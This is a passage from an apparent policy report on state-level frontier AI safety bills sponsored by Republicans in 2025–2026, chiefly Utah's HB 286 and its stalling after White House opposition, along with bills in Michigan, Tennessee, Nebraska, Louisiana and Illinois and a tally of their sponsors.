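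A more plausible risk is that a developer might withhold a model from Michigan customers to avoid the state's rules. That risk depends on how much the bill would add to what developers already do. Doris's point about voluntary safety plans suggests that the plans would cost little, but the yearly audits and quarterly reports could cost more. The companies also face laws in California, New York and Illinois. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the center-right think tank AEI, describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A company that already complies with those laws would have less to gain by withholding a model from Michigan.

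The Center also argued that trial lawyers would profit from class actions over violations of HB 4668. The bill does not provide for such suits. Only the attorney general could sue over plans, reports and audits, and only employees could sue over retaliation.

Its criticism of HB 4667 is stronger. That bill defines an AI system as, among other things, "any machine-based system that can process data", and the Center warned that this would include sorting a spreadsheet. A business owner could then face eight extra years in prison over a minor offense. The bill exempts some software that cannot act independently of its user, but the exemption is vague. The owner would also have to use the spreadsheet for the crime or intend to, though the crime would not have to be serious.

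The Center also objected that the bills would punish conduct that is already illegal, such as fraud. Lightner's example partly supports this, since a prosecutor could charge the scammer in it without a new law. The objection does not apply to HB 4668, because fraud laws do not require a developer to test its model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it.

The Michigan Chamber of Commerce's *House panel considers sweeping bill to regulate AI* (2025), published the day after the September committee vote, called HB 4668 "well-intentioned" but impractical. The Chamber feared that separate state laws would impose conflicting rules, and it wanted Congress to act instead. This objection is harder to answer than the prediction of an exodus, because Michigan's reporting schedule and audits would differ from other states' requirements even where the aims were the same.

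The Chamber also worried about businesses that use open-source tools (AI models and software that anyone can download and modify). HB 4668 would not regulate those businesses unless they met the spending tests. It could still affect them if a large developer stopped releasing open models for fear of being held responsible for how others used them.

Supporters of the bill also wanted a federal law, but Doris told the committee that Michigan should not wait for Congress or for a disaster at home. Fifteen months later, the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Attorney General Nessel Calls on Congress to Protect Americans from Unchecked AI* (2026) showed that Dana Nessel, the Democratic attorney general whose office would enforce HB 4668, was still asking Congress to act.

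## Utah: Doug Fiefia's bill and the White House's opposition

Utah's House Bill 286, the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act, had Republican sponsors in both chambers of a Republican-controlled legislature. Representative Doug Fiefia of Herriman introduced it in January 2026, and Senator Michael McKell sponsored it in the Senate. The bill combined duties much like those in SB 53 with new ones meant to protect children who use chatbots. A House committee approved it 8–0, but the White House called it "unfixable", and the session ended on March 6 without a final vote in the House.

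### What the bill would have required

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), the substitute text that the committee approved, has nearly the same thresholds as SB 53: at least 10^26 operations for a frontier model, and at least $500 million in yearly revenue for a developer to face the full duties. Smaller frontier developers would mainly have been barred from misleading the public about risks and from retaliating against whistleblowers.

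The bill would have required each large developer to publish and follow a safety plan for catastrophic risks. It defines those risks and the plan's contents much as SB 53 does. The plan would have had to cover the company's internal use of its own models as well as their release.

SB 53 has no equivalent of the bill's second document, the child protection plan. Large developers would have needed one if they operated a chatbot that minors were likely to use and that had at least a million monthly users.

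| | Public safety plan | Child protection plan |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Frontier models | Any general-purpose model the developer uses in such a chatbot |
| Harm in view | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Death, injury (including self-harm) or severe emotional distress of a minor |
| Published summary of risk assessments | Before releasing a new or substantially changed model | Before putting a new or substantially changed model into the chatbot |
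| Incident reports to the state | 15 days | 15 days |
| Faster report to police or a safety agency | 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | None |

The last row is odd for a bill that Fiefia presented mainly as a child safety measure. If a company discovered that its chatbot was encouraging a teenager toward suicide, it would have had 15 days to tell the state, and the bill would not have required it to alert anyone sooner. A chatbot company that had never trained a frontier model would have had no duties under the bill, however many children used its product.

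Child safety incidents would also have been hard to identify. A company would have had to decide whether a human who behaved as its chatbot did would legally count as intentionally or recklessly causing injury or severe distress. It would have had to make that judgment about conversations on a service with at least a million users.

The bill would also have required large developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models. These summaries could cover models never released to the public.

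The whistleblower clause was broader than SB 53's because it covered all employees of frontier developers, whatever their jobs. An employee who reported a serious danger or a violation to the state could sue over retaliation and win reinstatement, damages and double back pay. The company could recover its legal costs if the employee had no reasonable basis for suing.

The attorney general could seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with just enough revenue to qualify, the first fine would be at most 0.2% of its annual revenue.

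### What supporters said the bill left out

Supporters presented the bill as limited. The launch announcement, Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, said the bill would not create a new regulatory agency or impose "rigid technical rules". Companies would have reported to Utah's existing Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The Utah Legislature's *Fiscal Note 1st Sub. H.B. 286* (2026) estimated the ongoing cost to the state at $105,000 a year, compared with the $5 million to $10 million estimated for the new state office in an earlier version of SB 1047.

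Fiefia told the committee what the bill left out: "No content mandates, no government pre-approval, no micromanaging algorithms." Cabrera reported in *Utah bill requires AI companies to share safety plans* (2026) that Fiefia said he had already removed a mandatory outside audit and the creation of safety standards. The bill as introduced contained neither, so he apparently made those concessions while drafting it. Developers would still have had to describe how they used outside assessors.

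Justin Haskins, a vice president of the free-market Heartland Institute, defended the bill in *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (Washington Examiner, 2026). He wrote that it did "not hand trial lawyers a private right of action". That was true for the general public, so a parent could not have used the bill to sue over a chatbot's conduct, but employees could have sued over retaliation.

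Fiefia's broadest assurance was that the bill "doesn't touch development". It would not have told companies how to build a model or let the state block one. But it would have required them to follow a safety plan covering internal use and the security of unreleased models, so it would have affected their conduct before release. That effect became the main objection from Utah's Senate leadership.

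### Fiefia's case and the January hearing

At the committee hearing on January 27, Fiefia began with the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Raine's family has sued OpenAI, alleging that the chatbot helped him plan his death, according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026). Fiefia said OpenAI had rushed out the model Raine used in order to keep up with a competitor. "This was a business decision that put speed and market pressure ahead of safety," he told the committee.

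Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, who also endorsed HB 286, had made a similar argument about competition when he testified for Lightner's bill in Michigan. Fiefia's version cited harm that had already happened to a particular child, whereas Lightner's witnesses had relied on hypothetical disasters and a chess experiment.

The bill might not have prevented a death like Raine's. It would have required OpenAI to publish a child protection plan, and then a summary of its risk assessments before putting the new model into ChatGPT. But a company with an undemanding plan could still have released its model quickly. Fiefia later told the House that OpenAI "didn't follow their own safety protocols". If he was right, a legal duty to follow a published plan would have addressed that failure.

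Fiefia did not present himself as an opponent of the industry or President Trump. "I'm aligned with the goal of American AI leadership," he told Deseret News (2026) in January, and said he wanted to work with the administration. He said innovation was important for national security, "but we can't lose our children at the same time." He described the bill to the committee as a modest request: "just tell us how you're going to keep our kids safe."

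The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt sat beside Fiefia and testified as a father. *Bill seeks greater accountability from large AI companies on child safety* (Ginos, 2026) reports that he had spoken to people inside the biggest AI companies while researching a film. He argued that only profit guided those companies, so the industry needed laws. Most members of the public who spoke also supported the bill, and some parents described the anxiety and depression social media had caused in children.

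Andrew Wood of TechNet, a network of technology executives, argued that the bill went "well beyond" the laws in California and New York, with extra requirements and faster timelines. He was right about the extra requirements, since neither state required a child protection plan. His claim about timelines is harder to support, because Utah's deadlines for catastrophic incidents matched California's, and New York's 72-hour deadline was shorter than Utah's 15 days. Wood may have meant the start date. HB 286 was to take effect on May 6, 2026, two months after the session ended, whereas New York's law starts in 2027.

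Wood also objected that the bill combined two different problems in one framework, and said this made several provisions unworkable. A chatbot's safety for teenagers depends partly on the product built around the model, including age checks and crisis warnings, while a test for help with biological weapons concerns the model itself. But the bill gave each problem its own plan and definitions, so legislators could have separated the two halves without rewriting either.

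The committee approved the bill 8–0, with two members not voting, according to the official report of the Utah House of Representatives (2026).

### How the bill stopped

The full House took up HB 286 on February 5. Fiefia spoke for it and told Raine's story again. Majority Leader Casey Snider, a Republican, then moved to circle the bill, a motion that sets a bill aside but keeps its place on the calendar. The House never returned to it.

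A week later, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs issued a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), dated February 12. It says the White House is "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and calls it "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". It cites no provision of the bill and gives no legal argument.

UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* places the memo days before Snider's motion. The legislative history in PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), a bill tracker, shows that the motion came first, so the memo cannot have caused it.

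Private pressure may have contributed to it. According to Axios, which first reported the memo, White House officials had several conversations with Fiefia over two weeks and urged him not to move the bill forward. Those conversations apparently began around the start of February, so Snider could have known about them. But Senate leaders had raised doubts about the bill in January, and House leaders may simply have wanted more time.

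A source told Axios that the officials offered no changes that would make the bill acceptable, and that one official had told Fiefia there was nothing he could do to satisfy him. Axios reported that the memo went to Senate Majority Leader Kirk Cullimore, although the bill was still in the House. This gave House members reason to expect trouble in the Senate if they passed it.

Fiefia's first public response was conciliatory. He thanked the White House for its engagement and said that "we did not fully align on the path forward". He told KUER that he saw the memo as the start of a dialogue, not as an attempt to shut the bill down. That was a generous reading, since the memo called his bill unfixable, but he still needed Republican leaders to bring it back to the floor.

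Outside supporters were less restrained. Advocates in Utah put up billboards aimed at David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, and more than 50 Republican state legislators wrote to Trump objecting to the pressure. ParentsRISE!, a group that includes parents whose children died after online harms, asked Utah's leaders to revive the bill. *As White House blocks Utah AI bill* (Cabrera, 2026) reports that the group called the bill "the bare minimum" and criticized officials who would not discuss its contents.

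On March 3 the House sent HB 286 back to its Rules Committee. On March 6, the last day of the session, the House struck the bill's enacting clause, the words that would give it legal force. This was apparently routine, because the House did the same to another failed AI bill that day. BillTrack50 (2026) lists HB 286 among the bills that did not pass. KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm* initially said the bill had passed but was later corrected.

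Melissa McKay, policy director of the Utah-based Child First Policy Center, told Axios that the memo had "created enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom" the bill (*White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny*, 2026). The dates are consistent with the memo having kept the bill from returning to the floor, but they do not show that the House would have passed it otherwise.

### The case for one national framework

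The memo gave no reasons, but Trump had set out the administration's general position in an executive order he signed on December 11, 2025. He wrote that AI companies must be free to innovate and that "excessive State regulation thwarts this imperative". The order directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the commerce secretary to identify state laws that conflicted with national policy, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026). It also called for federal legislation to override conflicting state laws and threatened states with the loss of some federal funding.

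Sacks said the aim was to avoid a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". A frontier developer usually offers the same model nationwide, so it cannot easily follow Utah's rules only in Utah. If each state wrote its own definitions and deadlines, the developer would have to check every release and incident against all of them. It could meet the shortest deadline everywhere, but it would need separate reviews for definitions that covered different events, such as the child safety incidents in Utah's bill and the catastrophic incidents that California and New York cover.

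The dispute is also about who should decide, because a state that regulates a nationally available model affects people who cannot vote there. If several large states agree on a rule, companies may adopt it everywhere, and Congress would then be deciding whether to overturn an established standard. Axios noted that HB 286 and California's law together might create such a standard just as Congress prepared for another fight over preemption. A Republican state's participation would have made the standard harder to dismiss as a Democratic project.

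The administration also argued that excessive state rules could slow American companies in their competition with China. McKell said the White House had raised national security concerns about HB 286 in particular, but he did not explain them when KUER asked.

The most plausible concern is that the quarterly reports would have given Utah's small AI office information about the dangerous capabilities of unreleased models. Foreign intelligence services might want to steal that information. The bill partly addressed this risk by letting the office withhold sensitive information from its own reports and treat what companies sent it as protected records. It also let companies redact public documents for national security reasons and excluded lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk.

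Some of the administration's other arguments applied poorly to HB 286. Sacks warned that a patchwork of laws would especially hurt small startups, but the bill would not have required either plan from companies with under $500 million in revenue. Its duties on catastrophic risk also came largely from SB 53, so they would have added less to the patchwork than new rules would have. *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*, an article in Model Republic, a newsletter critical of Sacks, points out that he had praised New York's governor for bringing the RAISE Act closer to California's law.

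The same article credits the bill with making way for federal rules, though the bill's text supports only a narrow version of that claim. Utah's AI office could have created alternative procedures if federal reporting requirements became at least substantially equivalent, but the duties to write and follow the two plans would have remained.

The larger weakness in the administration's case was that Congress had not passed a national framework. Republican leaders there had also twice failed to enact a ban on state AI regulation. Stopping HB 286 therefore left large developers with no safety-plan requirement from either Utah or the federal government. The White House later released an outline for legislation that would override state laws it considered too burdensome, while allowing some rules to protect children. But Congress had still made no progress by April 2026, according to AP's *Trump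 wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2026).

### Did the executive order spare child safety laws?

Supporters of HB 286 accused the White House of breaking a promise. Sacks had said of state child safety laws, "We're not pushing back on that." According to an opinion article in Deseret News (2026), the administration had offered this assurance as a compromise with Trump voters who opposed the order, then "abruptly reneged" by targeting a Republican child safety bill in Utah.

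The written exception was narrower than that account suggests. Mintz's *White House AI Policy Update*, a law firm's newsletter, explains that section 8(b) of the order listed the kinds of state law that the administration should not ask Congress to override, including child safety protections. The section did not exempt every state law with a child safety purpose from all federal opposition, so the White House could oppose HB 286 without violating the order's text, although that was hard to reconcile with what Sacks had said.

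HB 286 was also only partly a child safety bill. It contained a chapter on chatbots, but it required plans against biological weapons and cyberattacks as well. Daniel McCay, a Republican state senator who opposed it, noted that it covered whistleblowers and the public disclosure of risks.

Given that distinction, the White House could have offered an obvious compromise by asking Fiefia to remove the catastrophic risk provisions and keep the child protection plan. If Axios's source is right, the White House never proposed this or any other change. This suggests that it objected to more of the bill than the order's wording required.

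Haskins argued that officials who disliked the definitions or penalties should have proposed amendments. He also appealed to states' rights under the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states or the people the powers not given to the federal government. He wrote that states had long been responsible for protecting consumers and children. This argument supports a state's authority to act where Congress has not, but it does not resolve the practical complaint about conflicting rules.

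Haskins also made a weaker argument, warning that companies might apply European or Chinese rules worldwide and leave Americans under standards written by governments that do not share their constitutional freedoms. HB 286 would not have prevented that, because a company that did business in Europe would still have had to follow European law as well as Utah's requirements.

Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, questioned the national security argument. He said Sacks had pushed to loosen controls on exports of Nvidia's AI chips to China, which Toscano considered a far greater risk than Fiefia's bill. That may show Sacks was inconsistent, but whether Utah should have held reports about unreleased models is a separate question.

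### What Utah's Republican leaders said

Utah's leaders had resisted federal limits on state AI laws before. In 2025, when Congress was considering a moratorium on such laws as part of Trump's budget bill, Fiefia wrote a letter opposing it. Utah House Republican leaders signed the letter, according to FOX 13 News' *Utah lawmakers break with Trump, oppose AI moratorium in 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*, and so did Cullimore.

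However, Cullimore had already distinguished Utah's existing AI laws from "foundational regulations", which restrict the technology that companies can develop, KSL reported in *How Trump's 'big beautiful bill' could wreck Utah's groundbreaking AI laws*. Utah regulated how businesses used AI with consumers, for example by requiring them to disclose it. This distinction put HB 286 in doubt because it allowed Cullimore to oppose the moratorium without supporting state duties on developers.

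He applied the same distinction to HB 286 in January, three weeks before the memo. He favored "a super light touch on the technology and the development of AI" and feared that Fiefia's bill would influence how companies made future models. He said the bill could "conflict with the intent of the executive order" and thought it needed work, but he did not declare it dead. Senate leaders believed at the time that the White House had "backed away" from challenging Utah's approach in court. Passing HB 286 might have changed that.

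House Speaker Mike Schultz sided partly with the White House after the memo, saying he could understand its concerns about states "telling the federal government around what to do on national security". HB 286, however, placed no duties on the federal government. Schultz promised that the House would keep studying the bill and would "for sure" move forward with another of Fiefia's bills, the Companion Chatbot Safety Act.

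The companion bill, HB 438, regulated what chatbots could say to minors and required hourly reminders that the chatbot was not human. It did not require planning for catastrophic risks. The House passed it 68–1 on February 20, but the Senate rejected it 12–15 on March 5, according to PRIA's *H.B. 438* (2026). Cullimore had predicted in January that the Senate would probably support it. The defeat suggests that HB 286 might have struggled in the Senate even if the House had brought it back, though senators may have had different objections to the two bills.

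Governor Spencer Cox criticized federal interference more openly. He said in Washington on February 19 that "regulation should be left to the states". But he too separated the development of models from their use. According to KUER, he objected less to a company building a model to compete with China, but would step in against one "selling sexualized chatbots to kids in my state". Those remarks support the child protection half of HB 286 much more clearly than the half on catastrophic risk.

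McCay's opposition was more general. He was "very skeptical of anyone trying to scare society into regulations" and said the bill "would have driven Utah out of the AI innovation business". Like the Mackinac Center's prediction about Michigan, this one is flawed because a covered company could not have escaped the duties by leaving the state, though it might still have avoided investing in a state it considered hostile.

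Kevin Frazier, a senior fellow at the Utah-based Abundance Institute, questioned the evidence for Fiefia's bills. He argued that AI companies already respond quickly to market pressure, and that the bills attributed deeper mental health problems to AI on the basis of a few unrepresentative users. He also raised a First Amendment concern about the state controlling what information users could get from AI. That concern applies more to the companion chatbot bill than to HB 286, which set no rules for what a model could output.

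### Fiefia after the session

After the session, Fiefia said HB 286 had been "meant to start an important conversation about AI transparency". He promised to keep working with industry and others before the next session to "refine the approach".

Fiefia was also challenging McCay in the Republican primary for state Senate District 18, and he made AI regulation a central issue of his campaign. By April he was criticizing the administration more directly than he had in February. At a gathering of Republican activists in Riverton, he summarized its position as "We want zero regulations on AI" and called that wrong. He said he agreed with much of what Trump said about taxes, but argued that standing up for states' rights mattered most when a fellow Republican was president, because it showed that the principle did not depend on party.

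Fiefia won the Republican nomination for the November general election. Early returns reported by the Daily Herald gave him 5,067 votes (69.08%) to McCay's 2,268 (30.92%). His conflict with the White House over AI evidently did not ruin him with Republican primary voters, though the margin does not show how many of them chose him because of HB 286. His win also removed one of the bill's Republican opponents from the Senate.

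## Republican legislators in other states

Republicans in at least three more states sponsored frontier AI safety bills in 2026: Jason Zachary and Ken Yager in Tennessee, Tanya Storer in Nebraska and Gregory Miller in Louisiana. None of these bills became law, and the Tennessee House passed its version only after removing the duties on frontier developers. In Illinois, eleven Republicans joined Democrats in cosponsoring the bill that became the state's frontier AI safety law.

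### Tennessee

Zachary, the deputy speaker of the Tennessee House, filed HB 1898 in January 2026, and Yager sponsored the matching Senate bill, SB 2171. Like Utah's HB 286, the Tennessee legislation addressed both catastrophic risks and child safety. According to BillTrack50, it would have required developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue to publish safety plans for catastrophic risks, and chatbot providers with over $25 million to have child safety plans. The $25 million threshold would have covered chatbot companies that Utah's bill left out.

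Zachary called the bill "the AI protection bill" and argued that Tennessee should not wait for Congress, according to Citizen Portal's *Tennessee committee advances AI‑safety bill requiring disclosures, AG reporting for major models* (2026), an AI-written summary of a committee hearing. He said that two in three teenagers use AI and 30% use it daily. Those figures support the bill's chatbot provisions much better than its provisions on catastrophic risk. A supporter quoted in UCBJ's *Series of lawsuits has alleged that AI chatbots contributed to the deaths* argued for the catastrophic risk provisions, citing AI-assisted attacks from North Korea and China and the danger of biological weapons.

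LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026) shows that three House panels approved the bill in March by votes of 7–0, 20–0 and 11–0. The bill still contained the frontier duties then, and Republicans hold a large majority in the House, so these votes are the best evidence that Tennessee Republicans other than the sponsors were willing to accept those duties.

The sponsors of the Tennessee bill then gave up its frontier duties. On March 24, Yager told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the bill was "dear to my heart" because it protected children. Two weeks later he supported an amendment that removed them, according to MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*. On April 16 the House adopted the same amendment, offered by Zachary, 92–1, and then passed the bill 94–0. Only the rules for chatbot providers remained, with fines of up to $50,000 per violation, according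 to the summary in the State of Tennessee's *Tracked and Passed Legislation* (2026).

The 94–0 vote is therefore not evidence of support for frontier AI safety legislation. The 92–1 vote does not prove opposition to it either, because a member who liked both halves of the bill might have followed the sponsor to save one of them.

MultiState attributes the cut to White House intervention. Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, who had testified for Lightner's bill in Michigan, gave a milder account. He told a Tennessee advisory council that the White House had reviewed the bill and that the text now reflected its feedback, according to StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* (2026). StateScoop could not establish which amendments the administration had proposed. The White House seems likely to have influenced the bill, but it may not have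 asked for this particular cut.

The amended bill resembled the compromise that the White House apparently never offered Fiefia in Utah, but it did not pass the Senate. BillTrack50's *TN SB2171* (2026) lists the Senate version as dead on April 24.

### Nebraska and Louisiana

Storer's bill in Nebraska, LB 1083, also paired safety plans for catastrophic risks with plans to protect children from chatbots. Storer is a Republican, although Nebraska's legislature is officially nonpartisan. Her bill used SB 53's revenue threshold and a similar definition of catastrophic risk. It would have let the attorney general update key definitions starting in 2027.

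At a hearing on February 9, Storer called the bill a "light approach" that would not affect startups, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *AI safety regulations considered*. She spoke about teenagers who had killed themselves after chatbots encouraged them, and said families deserved honesty from companies "deploying the most powerful AI systems in history". In the Nebraska Legislature's *Introducer's Statement of Intent* (2026), she also cited public safety and AI companies' own warnings.

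Storer said the bill complied with Trump's December 2025 executive order because the order allowed states to protect minors. That argument does not cover the half of her bill about catastrophic risk.

Nobody testified against LB 1083. Its supporters included the state attorney general's office, the Nebraska Family Alliance and the Nebraska Catholic Conference. Doris, who also testified, said most legislators lacked the expertise to write technical rules, so the state should let companies set their own standards and hold them to their promises.

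The Nebraska legislature nevertheless postponed LB1083 indefinitely on April 17, which ended its progress, according to LegiScan's *NE LB1083* (2026). MultiState includes Nebraska among the states where frontier bills stalled or changed after federal pressure. The short session may also have contributed, since bills there can fail because members run out of time.

Miller named his Louisiana bill, SB 474, the Protecting Louisiana's Infrastructure from Artificial Intelligence Risk Act. It was the only one of the three bills named after a threat other than harm to children, and its name recalls Devon Mathis's warning about the power grid in California. The Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 474* (2026) provides for catastrophic risk management, incident reports, whistleblower protections and penalties. PRIA's *LA SB474 2026RS* (2026) lists Miller, a Republican, as the only sponsor.

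The Senate commerce committee approved SB 474 without objection on April 15. Six days later, the full Senate amended the bill, then returned it to the calendar without voting on passage, according to the Louisiana Legislature's *SB474* (2026). The official history does not record why the bill stopped or why Miller introduced it.

### Republican cosponsors in Illinois

Illinois is the clearest case of Republicans helping to pass a frontier AI safety law. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, wrote SB 315, which passed the Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0 in May 2026. All five no votes came from Republicans, according to Capitol News Illinois. Democrats held 40 of the 59 Senate seats and 78 of the 118 House seats, so at least 12 Republican senators and 32 Republican representatives must have voted yes. The bill was stricter than California's SB 53, which had won much less Republican support.

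LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists 91 sponsors, of whom 11 are Republicans:

- **Senate:** Sue Rezin, Darby Hills, Chris Balkema, Donald DeWitte, Li Arellano, Sally Turner, John Curran and Erica Harriss
- **House:** Tony McCombie, Norine Hammond and Jeff Keicher

Curran and McCombie led their party in the two chambers, so other Republicans could support SB 315 without breaking with their leaders. Of the eight Republican senators who signed on to the bill, only Rezin did so before the Senate voted on May 21. The other seven signed on between May 27 and May 30, when doing so carried little risk because the bill had already passed their chamber easily.

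Rezin's support is better established. She is the deputy Republican leader in the Senate, and in February she cosponsored an earlier Edly-Allen bill, SB 3261. That bill included safety plans, whistleblower protections and outside audits of large developers (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3261*, 2026).

Republicans also influenced the text of SB 315. In committee on May 13, Curran objected that nothing in the bill would stop "my next-door neighbor" from serving as an auditor. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that amendments the following week specified who could conduct audits and what the audits should examine. The changes drew on requests from Senate Republicans, a state agency, the Secure AI Project and the AI company Anthropic. The amended bill kept the audit requirement, and Curran later cosponsored it.

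Support from OpenAI and Anthropic probably made a yes vote easier, because it weakened the claim that the bill would damage the industry. Other industry groups still objected. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of smaller AI companies, told legislators that audits would be an "expensive requirement" for startups with few or no lawyers. The audit requirement applied only to developers with over $500 million in revenue, but Kudon argued that more companies would reach that figure as AI spread.

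### Minnesota, Missouri and Florida

Minnesota's SF 4509, modeled on New York's RAISE Act, has no Republican sponsor. LegiList's *SF 4509* (2026) lists its sponsor as Erin Maye Quade of the Democratic-Farmer-Labor Party, Minnesota's branch of the Democrats. Maye Quade has worked on other AI bills with a Republican senator, Eric Lucero, but the ones described in the Minnesota Reformer's *Minnesota lawmakers seek to regulate artificial intelligence* concern chatbots and deepfakes. The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4509* (2026) lists only one action after the bill's introduction in March, the addition of a second sponsor.

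Missouri is not a confirmed case either, because MultiState calls the bill there a comprehensive AI liability bill. Liability rules determine who pays after harm occurs rather than requiring safety plans beforehand. The bill met resistance because the state might have lost $900 million in federal broadband funding. The same threat could deter Republicans from supporting a frontier bill.

MultiState also mentions a stalled frontier bill in Florida. The best-known Florida proposal, Governor Ron DeSantis's AI "Bill of Rights", mainly covered other matters, such as parental control over children's access to chatbots, but it still divided Republicans. House Speaker Daniel Perez refused to advance it because he thought the federal government should regulate AI, and DeSantis replied that the federal government was not acting, according to Levy (2026), in *Just months after Trump warned states not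 to regulate AI*.

### The letter to President Trump

On March 3, 2026, 51 Republican state legislators wrote to Trump objecting to federal pressure on their colleagues in Utah and elsewhere. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy advocacy group, organized the letter, according to MLex's *US state Republican lawmakers urge White House not to block AI laws* (2026). News coverage often puts the number of signers at 50 or "more than 50".

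The letter, published in full by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), has signers from 22 states. Thirteen were from Ohio, five from New Hampshire, and four each from Iowa and North Dakota. Two were from Utah, Representative Paul Cutler and Senator Heidi Balderree. None of the main Republican sponsors of the frontier bills signed, including Fiefia, whose bill had prompted the letter.

The signers praised the administration's commitment to American leadership in AI, then asked it to "discontinue efforts to block state AI laws" and work with them as partners. Their main argument was federalism, the division of power between the states and the national government. They described states as laboratories for policies that Congress could later adopt. They accepted that inconsistent rules could be a problem and offered to help coordinate, but said the White House seemed to want to stop the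 laws altogether.

Signing the letter did not commit a legislator to safety duties for frontier developers. The letter defends bills "aimed at mitigating risks at leading AI labs", but the public concerns it lists are deepfakes, manipulative design, undisclosed chatbots and data centers, and a legislator could sign it over those alone. Thad Claggett of Ohio, for example, was sponsoring a bill to deny AI systems legal personhood. He told Axios that Congress had difficulty with new technology and that "we are very interested in protecting our people".

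The White House did not directly answer Axios's questions about the letter. Later that month it released its framework for federal preemption, which was nearly the opposite of what the signers wanted. In June it told the Associated Press it was "eager to work with partners" to enact that framework. Levy reported that by then it had given no sign of suing a state over an AI law or withholding money.

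The letter and the votes in these states came before September 2026, so they do not show how state Republicans reacted to the administration's change of tone that autumn. Leading AI companies signed voluntary safety commitments with the White House in September, and in November Reuters reported that Trump said he did not mind guardrails. A less hostile president would make state bills safer for Republicans to sponsor, but opponents could argue that voluntary commitments make such bills unnecessary. Legislators in Utah, Tennessee, Nebraska and Louisiana would have to introduce new bills to try again, so the 2027 sessions will test both possibilities.

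### The count of sponsors

Seven Republicans and seven Democrats have led the frontier AI safety bills identified here, counting the main sponsor in each chamber. The Republicans come from five states and the Democrats from four.

| State and bill | Main sponsors | Party | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan HB 4668 | Lightner | Republican | No vote by the full House |
| Utah HB 286 | Fiefia, McKell | Republican | No final House vote |
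| Tennessee HB 1898 / SB 2171 | Zachary, Yager | Republican | Passed the House without frontier duties; failed in the Senate |
| Nebraska LB 1083 | Storer | Republican | Postponed indefinitely |
| Louisiana SB 474 | Miller | Republican | No final Senate vote |
| California SB 1047 | Wiener | Democratic | Vetoed |
| California SB 53 | Wiener | Democratic | Law |
| New York RAISE Act | Bores, Gounardes | Democratic | Law |
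| Illinois SB 315 | Edly-Allen, Didech | Democratic | Law |
| Illinois HB 4799 | Du Buclet | Democratic | Sent to the House Rules Committee |
| Minnesota SF 4509 | Maye Quade | Democratic | No vote |

Despite the equal numbers, Democrats sponsored all three bills that became law, and no Republican-sponsored bill passed even one chamber with its frontier duties intact. Edly-Allen also introduced at least two earlier versions of her bill, so counting bills instead of people would favor Democrats more.

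Cosponsors are harder to compare. Illinois has 80 Democratic sponsors and 11 Republican ones, and New York has two Republicans, Borrello and Palumbo. LegiScan lists 15 Republican sponsors and one Democrat for Tennessee's HB 1898, but some of them joined on the day the House removed the frontier duties, so they may have been supporting only a chatbot bill.

The count also does not exhaustively cover all 50 states. It could rise if the Missouri or Florida bills turn out to contain frontier duties, and it may miss similar bills that attracted little attention.

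Some of the Republican sponsors may have adapted a proposal that advocates were offering to both parties. Pluribus News' *AI bills fuse existential threat with child safety* identifies bills in Illinois, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah that combine catastrophic risk with child protection, and the Secure AI Project supported bills in all four states. Zachary's bill and Edly-Allen's SB 3261 had the same title, the Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act.

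## Why these Republicans supported the bills

The reason a legislator gives for a vote may not be the real one. Politicians choose arguments partly because those arguments are persuasive, and sometimes repeat ones that advocates have suggested. Most of the Republicans who voted for these bills gave no widely reported reason. Of the eight California Republicans known by name to have voted for SB 1047 or the final SB 53, only Mathis drew much press coverage for explaining his vote.

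Other evidence of their motives includes how they voted on related bills, when they took up the subject, and what they kept when they had to compromise. They may have feared catastrophic risk, distrusted large technology companies, wanted to protect children, or wanted to defend state authority. Advocacy groups may have persuaded them and given them draft text. Or a yes vote may have had so few drawbacks that they needed no strong reason. Several of these explanations could be true of the same person.

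### Catastrophic risk

A sponsor who feared mass harm would probably have said so and kept the duties meant to prevent it even when a simpler bill was available. Mathis's speech about the power grid and the name of Miller's Louisiana bill, which refers to infrastructure, fit this motive.

Fiefia's early statements were vaguer. In May 2025, eight months before he introduced HB 286, he wondered what AI would look like "if it's used by the wrong hands", according to the KSL profile *He once worked for Big Tech* (Beal-Cvetko, 2025). His choice of bills is better evidence of his motives. In the 2026 session he also sponsored HB 438, which dealt with chatbots and minors. Cullimore had told Deseret News that the Senate would probably support the chatbot bill and that HB 286 needed work. Fiefia still kept weapons and cyberattacks in HB 286, though he could have left them out if children had been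 his only concern.

Lightner's HB 4668 deals only with large-scale harm, but her quoted remarks were about scams. Someone behind the bill must have been concerned about such harm, and that could have been Lightner or the advocates who testified for the bill.

Zachary and Yager's reasons are harder to classify. When they cut their Tennessee bill, they dropped the duties on frontier developers and kept the chatbot rules, which concerned children. They may have judged that a narrower bill was better than none, but they may also have cared more about protecting children than about regulating frontier developers.

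### Distrust of large technology companies

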